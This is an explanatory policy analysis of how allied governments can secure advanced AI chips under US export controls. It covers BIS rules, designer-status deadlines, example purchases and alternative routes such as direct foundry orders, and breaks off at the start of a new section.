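# How allied states can secure advanced chips without relying on one country's export licences

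## How advanced chips reach a buyer, and why allies want another route

Accelerators are the processors that do the heavy arithmetic in AI data centres, and a country that wants to train or run large AI systems at home needs thousands of them. Most come from Nvidia, a Californian company that takes 81% of the world's revenue from data-centre chips, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* (2026). Nvidia designs the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The finished chips then fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that set out which goods, software and technology need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these rules.

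A ministry in Berlin or Warsaw that wants ten thousand accelerators for a public computing centre depends on a company in California, a factory in Taiwan and an agency in Washington. Other lawful routes have become attractive because the agency's terms have changed repeatedly since January 2025 and demand for AI chips has filled the factories. "Allied" here loosely covers states with a US defence treaty or a close security partnership, though Washington has not always favoured the same group of customers.

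### From design software to data centre

Engineers at American chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom describe an accelerator's circuit in code, and design software turns that code into a physical layout of many billions of transistors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software. Nobody lays out a modern chip by hand, so designers in Paris or Seoul usually use American software too.

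The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea in second place. The foundry prints the layout, layer by layer, onto discs of silicon called wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the lithography machines needed for the finest layers. A wafer can spend three months or more in the plant.

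TSMC has rivals in "leading-edge" chips, which are made with the newest processes, at present about 3 nanometres and below. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But these were a laptop processor and a phone processor that the companies had designed for themselves, so they are limited evidence that either could manufacture an accelerator for a foreign government.

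The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix of South Korea leads this market, followed by Samsung and the American firm Micron, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists all three as its memory suppliers. HBM can also need a foundry, because the bottom layer of the stack, called the "base die", can be a logic chip. TrendForce counts base dies among the new advanced orders at Samsung's foundry.

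Advanced packaging joins the logic chips and the HBM into one working accelerator. TSMC also leads in packaging. Its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) process mounts the pieces side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. IDC (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for 3-nanometre production and 125,000 for CoWoS. A shortage at either step delays the finished accelerator.

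Contract manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers. Nvidia uses Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. The servers go into data centres, whose largest operators, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are also American. A government can own the servers or rent time on someone else's. Renting is quicker, but it adds another company subject to US orders.

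Most of the physical work in this chain happens outside the United States. US licensing still applies because the foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

### A finished accelerator or a batch of wafers

Almost every government buyer buys finished accelerators, either from Nvidia or AMD or, more often, inside servers from a company that has already bought them. The designer has booked foundry capacity, secured the memory, paid for the packaging, discarded the defective parts and written the software. The buyer pays a large margin for this and gets a product that works on delivery, but the designer decides which customers to serve first.

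A customer that orders wafers gives the foundry a chip design and receives processed silicon. The customer usually pays for the whole wafer even if some of the chips on it don't work. Before a government could use the chips, someone would still have to buy HBM, arrange packaging and testing, and supply software that AI developers are willing to use.

Rough arithmetic suggests that memory and packaging constrain a large order more than wafers do. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the largest chip that current lithography machines can print in one exposure is about 860 square millimetres, so around 60 whole chips fit on a wafer. Nvidia's recent flagship accelerators each join two chips of about that size with eight stacks of HBM, so one wafer yields at most 30 accelerators, and fewer after defects. An order for 100,000 accelerators, very large for most governments, needs some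 3,300 wafers before losses. That is about 2% of TSMC's target for monthly 3-nanometre output, but the order also needs 800,000 stacks of HBM and room on the packaging lines.

An allied government's order is small compared with TSMC's output, but the government lacks a chip design and reserved production capacity, and both take years to arrange. Ordering wafers directly gives a buyer capacity at the foundry in its own name, which buying from Nvidia does not. But the buyer then has to do the work Nvidia would otherwise do, including designing the chip, or hire someone who can.

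### Three ways a supply can fail

Licence risk is the risk that a government will refuse a sale, delay it or attach conditions to it. In October 2023 the US government extended its licensing requirements for Nvidia's stronger chips to groups of countries that include Vietnam and two longstanding US security partners, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia warns investors in its *2026 Annual Report* that licences, even when granted, have been temporary or have carried burdensome conditions on how customers install, maintain and use the products, and that a business opportunity can disappear before the government decides.

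US licences for Nvidia's sales to China, a rival rather than an ally, indicate how far conditions can go. In August 2025 US officials licensed some sales of a chip called the H20 and said they expected at least 15% of the revenue, a demand that never appeared in a published regulation. A February 2026 licence for another chip, the H200, requires inspection in the United States before delivery, which exposes each chip to a 25% import tariff. Nothing suggests that Washington plans the same for Japan or France, but a buyer assessing licence risk should consider payment or monitoring conditions at least as seriously as outright refusal.

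Queue risk is the danger that a supplier serves other customers first when chips are short, so a buyer may have to wait even if it holds every permit it needs. TrendForce found that demand for AI server chips kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC had already reported wafer price rises of more than 5%. A health ministry seeking 5,000 accelerators in such a quarter would compete with cloud companies that order hundreds of thousands, return every year and pay in advance.

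Interruption risk is the danger that production or shipping stops. The standard example is a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off the leading foundry, the leading packaging lines and much of the server assembly at once. Nvidia describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia, though it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. A brief interruption occurred in April 2024, when a strong earthquake made TSMC evacuate some of its plants, but most of the machines were running again within a day. A blockade could last for months, and it would harm American buyers as much as allied ones.

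Solving one of these problems can leave the other two in place. A factory in Arizona would keep supplying accelerators during a blockade of Taiwan, but their export would depend even more plainly on Washington. A permanent exemption from licensing would not help a buyer at the back of the queue get chips sooner. Every route below therefore has to pass a separate test for each problem.

### What Washington has asked of allies since 2025

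Of these risks, licence risk has changed most, though mostly in written rules rather than in practice. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the most advanced AI chips and sorted countries into groups (Mondaq, 2025). Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could receive unlimited quantities. About two dozen destinations, mainly countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. All other countries could receive chips only up to a cap.

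BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The default was 790 million TPP per country. Nvidia's 2022 H100 accelerator has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the default allowed about 50,000 of them. A country could get up to twice the default if its government gave Washington satisfactory security commitments. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap, then deny them.

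The capped group included Israel and three NATO members, Poland, Portugal and Greece. Companies from the 18 favoured countries could apply for a special status that let them set up data centres in most of the world, but only if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips inside the favoured group.

None of this took practical effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until a chip rule of November 2026 formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). During that time, exporters who wanted to know the policy towards Portugal had only an unenforced regulation and the promise of a replacement.

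A draft replacement surfaced in early March 2026. It had no favoured tier. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, described a system in which AI chips could go nowhere in the world without US approval, with case-by-case reviews by the Commerce Department's licensing office. Reuters saw a document that tied the conditions to the size of the installation, and The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carried the details:

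| Size of installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence; to win an exemption, the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient accepts software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

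The Commerce Department said publicly that it wanted to formalise the approach of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help against smuggling to China. But he objected to its worldwide reach, which he said raised concerns that the administration meant to use the rule as leverage in negotiations with allies.

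The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reports that an official insisted it had only ever been a draft, and that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration. The table above was never policy, but it shows allied buyers which demands officials thought worth including in a draft.

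Three months later Washington did cut off allied users, but from software rather than chips. On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

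The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, though it had an interest in doing so as the company under the order. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went first to a set of American organisations, after the government gave approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still arranging access for a wider group of American and foreign partners.

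*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. It concludes that a producing state can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances. The lesson is narrower for chips, because a letter from Washington can cut off a model on Anthropic's servers but cannot stop an accelerator that is already installed abroad. The parallel is closest for governments that rent computing power from American companies and for buyers whose orders have not yet shipped. But any buyer could face new restrictions imposed the same way, by a single letter sent on a Friday afternoon that took effect immediately and made no exception for allies.

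### The case that allies can already buy what they need

Washington did not refuse accelerators to any of the 18 favoured countries in these episodes, and that should count for a lot. The caps never restricted sales, and the March draft lasted about two weeks in official review. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that existing chip flows looked broadly normal. Before the November 2026 rule, US controls required licences for deliveries to some 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule added five more, but Germany, Japan and Britain are in neither group. Washington has meanwhile been courting partners through Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains.

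US controls also serve a purpose that most allies share, which is to keep advanced computing power from China's military and its leading AI companies. Their weak point is diversion, in which chips, or access to them, reach a buyer the rules exclude. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, calls diversion through third countries "real" and "big", and points to recent smuggling cases. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from renting abroad the chips they may not import. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban US chips for data centres in allied countries; under its data-centre control, the need for a licence depends on whether the centre will serve such customers on a large scale. If an ally builds a supply route outside American licensing,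 smugglers may be able to use it too, and the ally would have to police it itself.

McGuire thinks a country that turns away from American AI chips will get none at all, not even Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski take the exposure seriously, but still judge that a sovereign AI capability is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. For a government in Berlin or Tokyo, the queue for chips is probably the more pressing worry at present, and it would waste money by trying to escape a licence requirement that does not apply to it.

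That argument is good for the closest allies but quickly gets weaker for more distant ones. The five countries that came under licensing in November 2026 are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Brazil is formally a major non-NATO ally. The rule also has a mechanism for adding destinations, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

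Even for the inner circle, normal chip deliveries this year do not guarantee later ones, and a data centre takes years to plan and build. Wolf worried that a company might decide to build in a country and find a month or a year later that Washington had embargoed it. Poland's position, for example, has changed repeatedly. On paper, it was under a cap in January 2025, and by May it had been promised that there would be no cap. In early March 2026 it faced the prospect of giving government assurances for any large purchase, but after 13 March it no longer did. A Polish official approving a computing centre due to open in 2029 has to guess which of those positions will hold when the servers are ready to ship.

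## Finding out which country's law follows the chip

The Polish official can find out what US law requires of a purchase today, though not what it will require in 2029. Other countries' laws may apply too, since Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and other producing states have their own export controls. The American rules usually matter most because they cover chips that never enter the United States.

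Export lawyers distinguish between whether a chip is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US law applies to it, and whether a particular delivery needs a licence. Buyers tend to confuse the two. Deliveries to close allies usually don't need a licence. For example, nearly every accelerator in a German data centre is subject to the EAR, but hardly any needed a licence to get there.

Six facts settle both questions, and it saves work to establish them in this order:

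1. The place of manufacture. US law applies to any chip that comes from an American factory or passes through the country. For other chips, the next step decides.
2. The US technology, software and equipment behind the chip. If neither the foreign direct product rule nor the de minimis rule covers it, the EAR does not apply and the remaining steps fall away.
3. The performance class. The licences that matter here apply only to advanced chips and the equipment that contains them.
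4. The designer. A foundry may need a licence because of who designed the chip, even for delivery to a close ally.
5. The destination.
6. The user, including any company that rents the chip's computing power from another country.

BIS measures performance in TPP, the unit of the old country caps. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, which is less than a third of an H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance is high enough for its area. BIS added the area measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by using more, smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Any accelerator that a government would want for training large AI models far exceeds both TPP thresholds.

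### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology or software. A "direct product" is whatever comes immediately from using a technology or a piece of software. The rule also covers the output of a factory whose essential equipment derives from US technology. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* points out that the goods need not contain any American parts.

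An accelerator made by TSMC qualifies on several grounds, any one of which can be enough. Its designers almost certainly used software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC etched, coated and inspected the wafers with machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all five of them Californian companies.

The advanced computing version of the rule adds lists of products and destinations. The products are accelerators, the computers that contain them and some related technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* gives the destination as "any location worldwide", while the 2023 version went that far only for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS kept the worldwide scope when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A German buyer therefore no longer faces even an unenforced licence requirement,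 but its chips remain under American jurisdiction.

The de minimis rule deals with parts instead of tools. It brings a foreign-made product under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. Content is "controlled" if it would need a licence for the product's destination. The rule can therefore cover a French-built machine shipped to Vietnam but not the same machine shipped to Spain.

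The 25% threshold helps a European server maker less than it seems to. According to the National Law Review (2026), an accelerator that is subject to the EAR stays subject to it inside a foreign-made board or server, however small its share of the price. Even when a company gets below 25%, the foreign direct product rule still applies to the chip inside.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS posted its new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. Readers who look up BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever they expect "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. Together with the older controls that it keeps, the rule leaves six main reasons why an advanced chip may need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes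 most of them:

| Reason for the licence | What it covers | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Older country lists | Deliveries to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia | Under the 2023 rule, countries that also belong to the partner groups A:5 or A:6 |
| Five new countries | Deliveries to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
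| United Arab Emirates | Deliveries to the country | Deals that involve only certain preapproved entities |
| The buyer's headquarters | Any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in group D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips go | None of general use |
| Data-centre use | Centres outside the US that give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP | Systems that only rank or suggest products and content, if someone reports them to BIS |
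| The designer | Shipments of 3A090.a chips by foundries and packaging companies, to any destination | Designers with approved or authorized status |

The Emirates were already on the 2023 list of countries to which exports need a licence, so the exception for preapproved entities may matter more to them than the licence requirement. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the Emirates.

For the five newly listed countries, the American exception makes it easier to rent accelerators than to own them. A Thai ministry that builds its own computing centre needs a licence for the accelerators. An American cloud company can build one nearby without a licence, provided its supplier sends BIS the monthly report. The ministry could then rent time from that company, but it would give up control of the hardware. BIS will judge licence applications case by case and consider, among other things, how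 well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement.

The data-centre control is the part that governments in the inner circle are most likely to encounter. The 12 million TPP threshold is a total across chips, and it counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, not the centre's full capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s each to exceed the threshold. Separate sites count together if they share work over a network.

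An exporter must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A public computing centre that treats its user list as confidential will have to decide how much of it to show an American supplier.

BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. BIS now says this wording always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises anyone who broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes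 that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress never passed.

A court might therefore cut back the data-centre control. That would help companies that rent out computing power but do little for a buyer worried about hardware, because the doubts about BIS's authority concern services, not chip shipments.

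### Approved and authorized designers

The designer licence grew out of a problem at foundries. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced accelerators might design its own and order them from a foundry outside China, perhaps through a shell company. The foundry sees a layout and a customer's name, which may not be enough to tell what the chip is for or who really ordered it.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or authorized status, or if a qualifying foundry or packaging company attests to the finished chip's features, for example that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.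 An attestation can clear a phone processor but not an accelerator that belongs under 3A090.a.

The November rule narrowed the attestation route for designers in countries of concern. The bigger change for allies is in section 744.23 of the EAR, which now requires a licence to send any 3A090.a chip to any destination, including allies such as France and Japan, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

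BIS keeps a public list of approved designers. The first version, from January 2025, had about thirty companies, most of them American, but it also included Infineon, Nokia and Sony. To join, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the request includes details of ownership, a description of the products, and consent to on-site reviews by BIS. The End-User Review Committee, a body of several US departments, makes the decision. A designer that a European state funds for the sake of independence would therefore have to consent to on-site reviews by BIS to join the list.

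There is no list of authorized designers, and until the end of 2026 a designer does not need to apply for the status. A company qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, and if neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country. Group A:1 consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control forum, and A:5 contains the countries that get the most favourable treatment under the EAR. Together the two groups include Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and nearly all of NATO. Israel is in neither group, so designers headquartered there cannot be authorized.

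Automatic status was originally due to end on 13 April 2026. Six days before that, BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026 through its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). Applications for approved status must reach BIS by the new date, and applicants may then count as authorized for another 180 days. If the 180 days run from the deadline, they end on 29 June 2027. The rule's summary is loosely worded, so each designer should ask BIS to confirm when its own period starts.

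As the rule is written, a designer that does not apply loses its status in January. A designer that applies but has no answer after 180 days loses its status at that point, and its foundry then needs a licence for each accelerator it ships. Chipmaking takes long enough that a batch started in April 2027 may not leave the plant until after the designer's status has lapsed.

BIS might extend the deadline again, as it did in April, when it said that companies needed more time to apply and its own staff needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extra months to produce about 20 more approved designers, which suggests that it intended the list to grow and not to keep allies out. But a second extension might also come in the last week, so a designer takes a needless risk by waiting for one instead of applying.

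### Four purchases

In the first example, a German ministry buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for a public computing centre. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan with American tools, so they are subject to the EAR, and they are well inside the strict performance class. Nvidia is an approved designer. Germany is in Country Groups A:1 and A:5 and is not on any list of countries to which exports need a licence. If German universities and agencies use the machines, the sale needs no licence.

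The ministry still takes on obligations that last as long as the hardware. The seller must tell it that a later change to a restricted use requires permission from BIS. Suppose the centre rents spare capacity to Kuka, a robot maker in Augsburg whose parent, Midea, has its headquarters in China. Kuka and all similarly owned customers can together use up to 757 H100s' worth of computing power. Above that, the centre needs an American licence to serve them, even though it and Kuka are both in Germany. The centre therefore has to know the ultimate owner of every customer.

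A French company that designs its own accelerator and has TSMC make it is in a less secure legal position than the German ministry. The chip is subject to the EAR because of the design software and TSMC's equipment, even if all the engineers and funding are French. Until 31 December 2026, the company is authorized automatically if it has no Chinese parent, and TSMC can ship the accelerators to France without a licence. After that date, the company needs a pending application and, eventually, approval.

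So an ally that develops its own design to depend less on American suppliers takes on a legal dependence that Nvidia's customers do not have. The German ministry's GPUs need no licence, because Nvidia already has designer status. Approval may well be routine for a French company with clean ownership, but without it, every chip of the French design needs a licence. A government that funds such a design should make the application to BIS a condition of its first payment.

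An Israeli-designed accelerator made by TSMC now needs a licence, even for delivery back to Israel, unless its designer is already on the approved list. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers not on the list. They can apply for approved status, but they do not get the 180 days of cover that a French applicant gets while waiting. An Israeli ministry that wants Nvidia accelerators seems to be in much the same position as the German one, since Israel was not on the 2023 list of licensed destinations and is not among the five new ones. The rules therefore make it easier for Israel to buy American designs than to use its own.

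Israeli designers of smaller chips, such as processors for cars, may lose the attestation routes. The National Law Review lists designers in group D:4, which includes Israel, among those who lose them. But BIS's own summary limits the change to designers in destinations where advanced chips need a licence, which seems to leave Israel out. An Israeli designer should get a lawyer's opinion on this before booking capacity.

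Finally, suppose a Japanese company has an accelerator made by Rapidus, the state-backed Japanese foundry developing a 2-nanometre process from technology licensed from IBM. Even if the chip never leaves Japan, it is a direct product of US technology, through IBM's process and any American equipment in the plant. Handing it to a customer in Tokyo is an in-country transfer, which the EAR covers in the same way as an export. As a foundry, Rapidus is subject to the same presumption as TSMC, and its Japanese customer must meet the same deadline as the French company. If the designer is authorized and the user is an ordinary Japanese one, no licence is needed.

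Rapidus is also tied to US export law through its know-how. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, notes that this can happen through emails, training sessions and facility tours. Rapidus sent engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York, so new restrictions could slow the transfer of know-how as well as the sale of chips. A Japanese plant protects a buyer much better than a Taiwanese one against a blockade of Taiwan, but about equally against a refused licence.

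### What Washington could bring under licence tomorrow

Three of these four cases require no licence today. But all four chips are subject to the EAR, so US officials could add a licence requirement in several ways without extending their jurisdiction.

The simplest is to name another country. Under the November rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the list of five without a vote in Congress, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS chose the first five because of the risk of diversion, and it would presumably need a similar reason to add another. It has also said it may act against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. A lower status could affect designers too, because a country that dropped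 out of both A:1 and A:5 would put its chip companies in Israel's position.

According to WilmerHale, a new provision also lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items going to certain persons or destinations. The National Law Review ties this power to the data-centre control, so BIS would have to see an unacceptable risk that restricted customers would use the machines. That is narrower than a general power to stop sales to Germany, although BIS itself would judge the risk.

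Officials could also impose the licence requirement by not deciding on an application for designer status. If BIS left a French application unanswered for 180 days, the requirement would start without any announcement. Nothing suggests that BIS plans this, but a short-staffed agency with a backlog could do it by accident, which deserves more worry than deliberate obstruction.

Any of these changes could come quickly, because American export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first. In November, the old terms still applied for 30 days to goods already in transit, but not to servers still in a warehouse. SEMI's timeline of chip controls lists six dates between October 2022 and January 2025, so anyone spending three years building a data centre should expect several changes before it opens.

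Licences can also carry terms that affect a buyer's place in the queue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made some licences for China depend on the exporter not diverting foundry capacity from American customers. No such condition applies to allies, but if one did, an ally with a licence could still have to wait behind every American order.

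Washington probably won't require licences for chip exports to its closest allies. American companies want the sales, and licensing every German order would overwhelm BIS, which has already had to extend a deadline partly to process chip designers' applications. When BIS widened its country lists in 2023, it promised to presume approval for most destinations outside the embargoed group. A ministry in Berlin can reasonably treat a new licence requirement as unlikely in any given year, but it should still settle in the contract who bears the cost if Washington imposes one between payment and delivery.

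### Whether a buyer can design out the US content

If a chip falls under the EAR because it was made with American tools, an ally could in principle avoid the rules by making it without them. Design software is the first obstacle. Two of the three large suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third belongs to Siemens, a German company, but it was an American business before Siemens bought it, and much of the development still happens in the United States. When BIS sent all three suppliers letters in May 2025 restricting sales of design software to China, Siemens cut off Chinese customers until BIS lifted the restriction in July. Open-source tools exist, but engineers use them mainly for older processes.

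Factory equipment is a bigger obstacle. Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands make excellent machines for many steps, and ASML makes the lithography systems. But no company runs a leading-edge production line without American equipment, and KLA's inspection machines are especially hard to replace. Even ASML's most advanced systems use a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. To do without American equipment, a foundry would have to rebuild and requalify a whole line, and even a very large government order is far too small to pay for that.

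Washington can also change which products its law covers. In December 2024 it extended its control over chipmaking machines to foreign models that contain any American chip, and it told exporters to presume that every such machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the change affects virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. The change restricts deliveries to China and to certain listed factories, so allied plants can still buy the machines. But even if a toolmaker spent years replacing American technology, one cheap American controller chip could still bring its machine under US law.

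European companies have tried something similar with satellites. In 1999 the United States placed commercial satellites under its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), after American companies had shared technical information with China while investigating failed launches. Under ITAR, a single controlled American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under US control, however little of the satellite's value it accounted for. In practice this kept satellites with such parts off cheap Chinese rockets. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded with a version of its Spacebus satellite that it marketed as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets carried several into orbit.

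American officials then investigated the parts and found that Aeroflex, a US electronics company, had sold components as free of arms controls when they were not, and that some were in the French satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement in 2013, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the ITAR-free line. The French company had relied on its supplier's paperwork and had no easy way to know that the classification was wrong.

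A year later Washington moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. The French product may have contributed to this change, since American manufacturers had complained for years about losing business to Europe, but a wider reform of export controls was already under way. The threshold for American satellite parts stayed at zero for China. European manufacturers could therefore trade more easily with most of the world, but they gained no easier access to Chinese launches, which were the reason they had removed the American parts.

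Washington would have much less reason to object to an allied government that wants accelerators for its own hospitals and universities than it did with a satellite on a Chinese rocket. But the engineering would be far harder. Alcatel Space had to find substitutes for a list of components, and European suppliers already made many of them. A chip buyer would have to replace the design software and much of the equipment in a factory it does not own, to avoid a licence that most allies do not currently need. For a French or Japanese designer, applying to BIS before 31 December 2026 costs far less and deals with the licence requirement it is most likely to meet.

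## Ordering chips directly from a foundry

A ministry cannot order Nvidia accelerators from TSMC, because Nvidia owns the designs and TSMC makes them only for Nvidia. A government that wants to order wafers in its own name first needs the rights to a design. The designer also needs a qualifying status under US rules, or the foundry will need a licence to ship.

A government can get those rights by using a chip that an allied company has already designed, by paying a design-service company to develop a custom one, or by funding a new public design.

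### Where the design comes from

Using an existing chip design is the quickest option. Two South Korean start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, sell accelerators for inference, which means running AI models rather than training them. A ministry can buy finished cards from them and leave the designer to hold the production slot at the foundry. Or it can license the design and order the wafers itself, which gives it its own slot but much more to organise.

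Britain may become an early test. *Rebellions targets 100-plus NPU racks as UK steps up chip spending* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rebellions wants to install more than 100 racks there through Callosum, a British AI infrastructure start-up. Each rack holds 32 accelerators, according to Clubic's *Cette start-up coréenne va casser les prix de l'IA*, so the plan would involve more than 3,200. That would be enough for a useful public computing centre, but in August the plan was still a sales target, not an order.

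The designer may also be bought. If Nvidia bought Rebellions, for example, Nvidia could decide which customers come first. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l’étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes Rebellions' success abroad to its freedom from American quotas, which it would lose in a takeover, but this overstates the legal difference because the EAR already apply to the chip. Jacobs's *Startup FuriosaAI moves toward mass production* reports that FuriosaAI
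 turned down Meta's attempt to buy it in 2025.

The customer for a custom chip specifies what it must do, and a design-service company turns the specification into a layout and deals with the foundry. Alchip in Taiwan does this work, as does Broadcom for the largest customers. In September 2026, the South Korean company SEMIFIVE began volume production of an inference accelerator for the start-up HyperAccel on Samsung's 4-nanometre process. According to *SEMIFIVE begins HyperAccel chip production on Samsung 4nm as capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026), this was SEMIFIVE's first large production programme on that process, and the Samsung line was already running at full capacity. A ministry would bring less to such a project than HyperAccel, a chip company with its own architecture.

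Publicly funded chip designs take the longest. Fujitsu is developing an inference chip for Rapidus's 1.4-nanometre process, at a cost of about $350 million (3.4 billion Swedish kronor). Japan's public funding agency NEDO is paying most of it, according to ETN's *Japanskt neuronnätschip i 1,4 nm om tre år*, and Rapidus does not expect to start production on that process until about 2029. The European Union has budgeted €240 million for DARE, a project to develop three kinds of processor.

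Design-service contracts are rarely public, but the start-ups' fundraising gives some idea of the cost. Rebellions has raised $850 million since 2020 and Axelera, a Dutch designer, over $450 million since 2021. FuriosaAI, founded in 2017, reached volume production of its current chip in January 2026 and raised another $620 million in October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). These sums also paid for sales staff, earlier chips and work on the next ones. A reasonable planning assumption for a single large accelerator is $500 million and four years, whether the design is custom or public. A buyer that orders an existing chip avoids most of that cost and time.

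### The purchase, step by step

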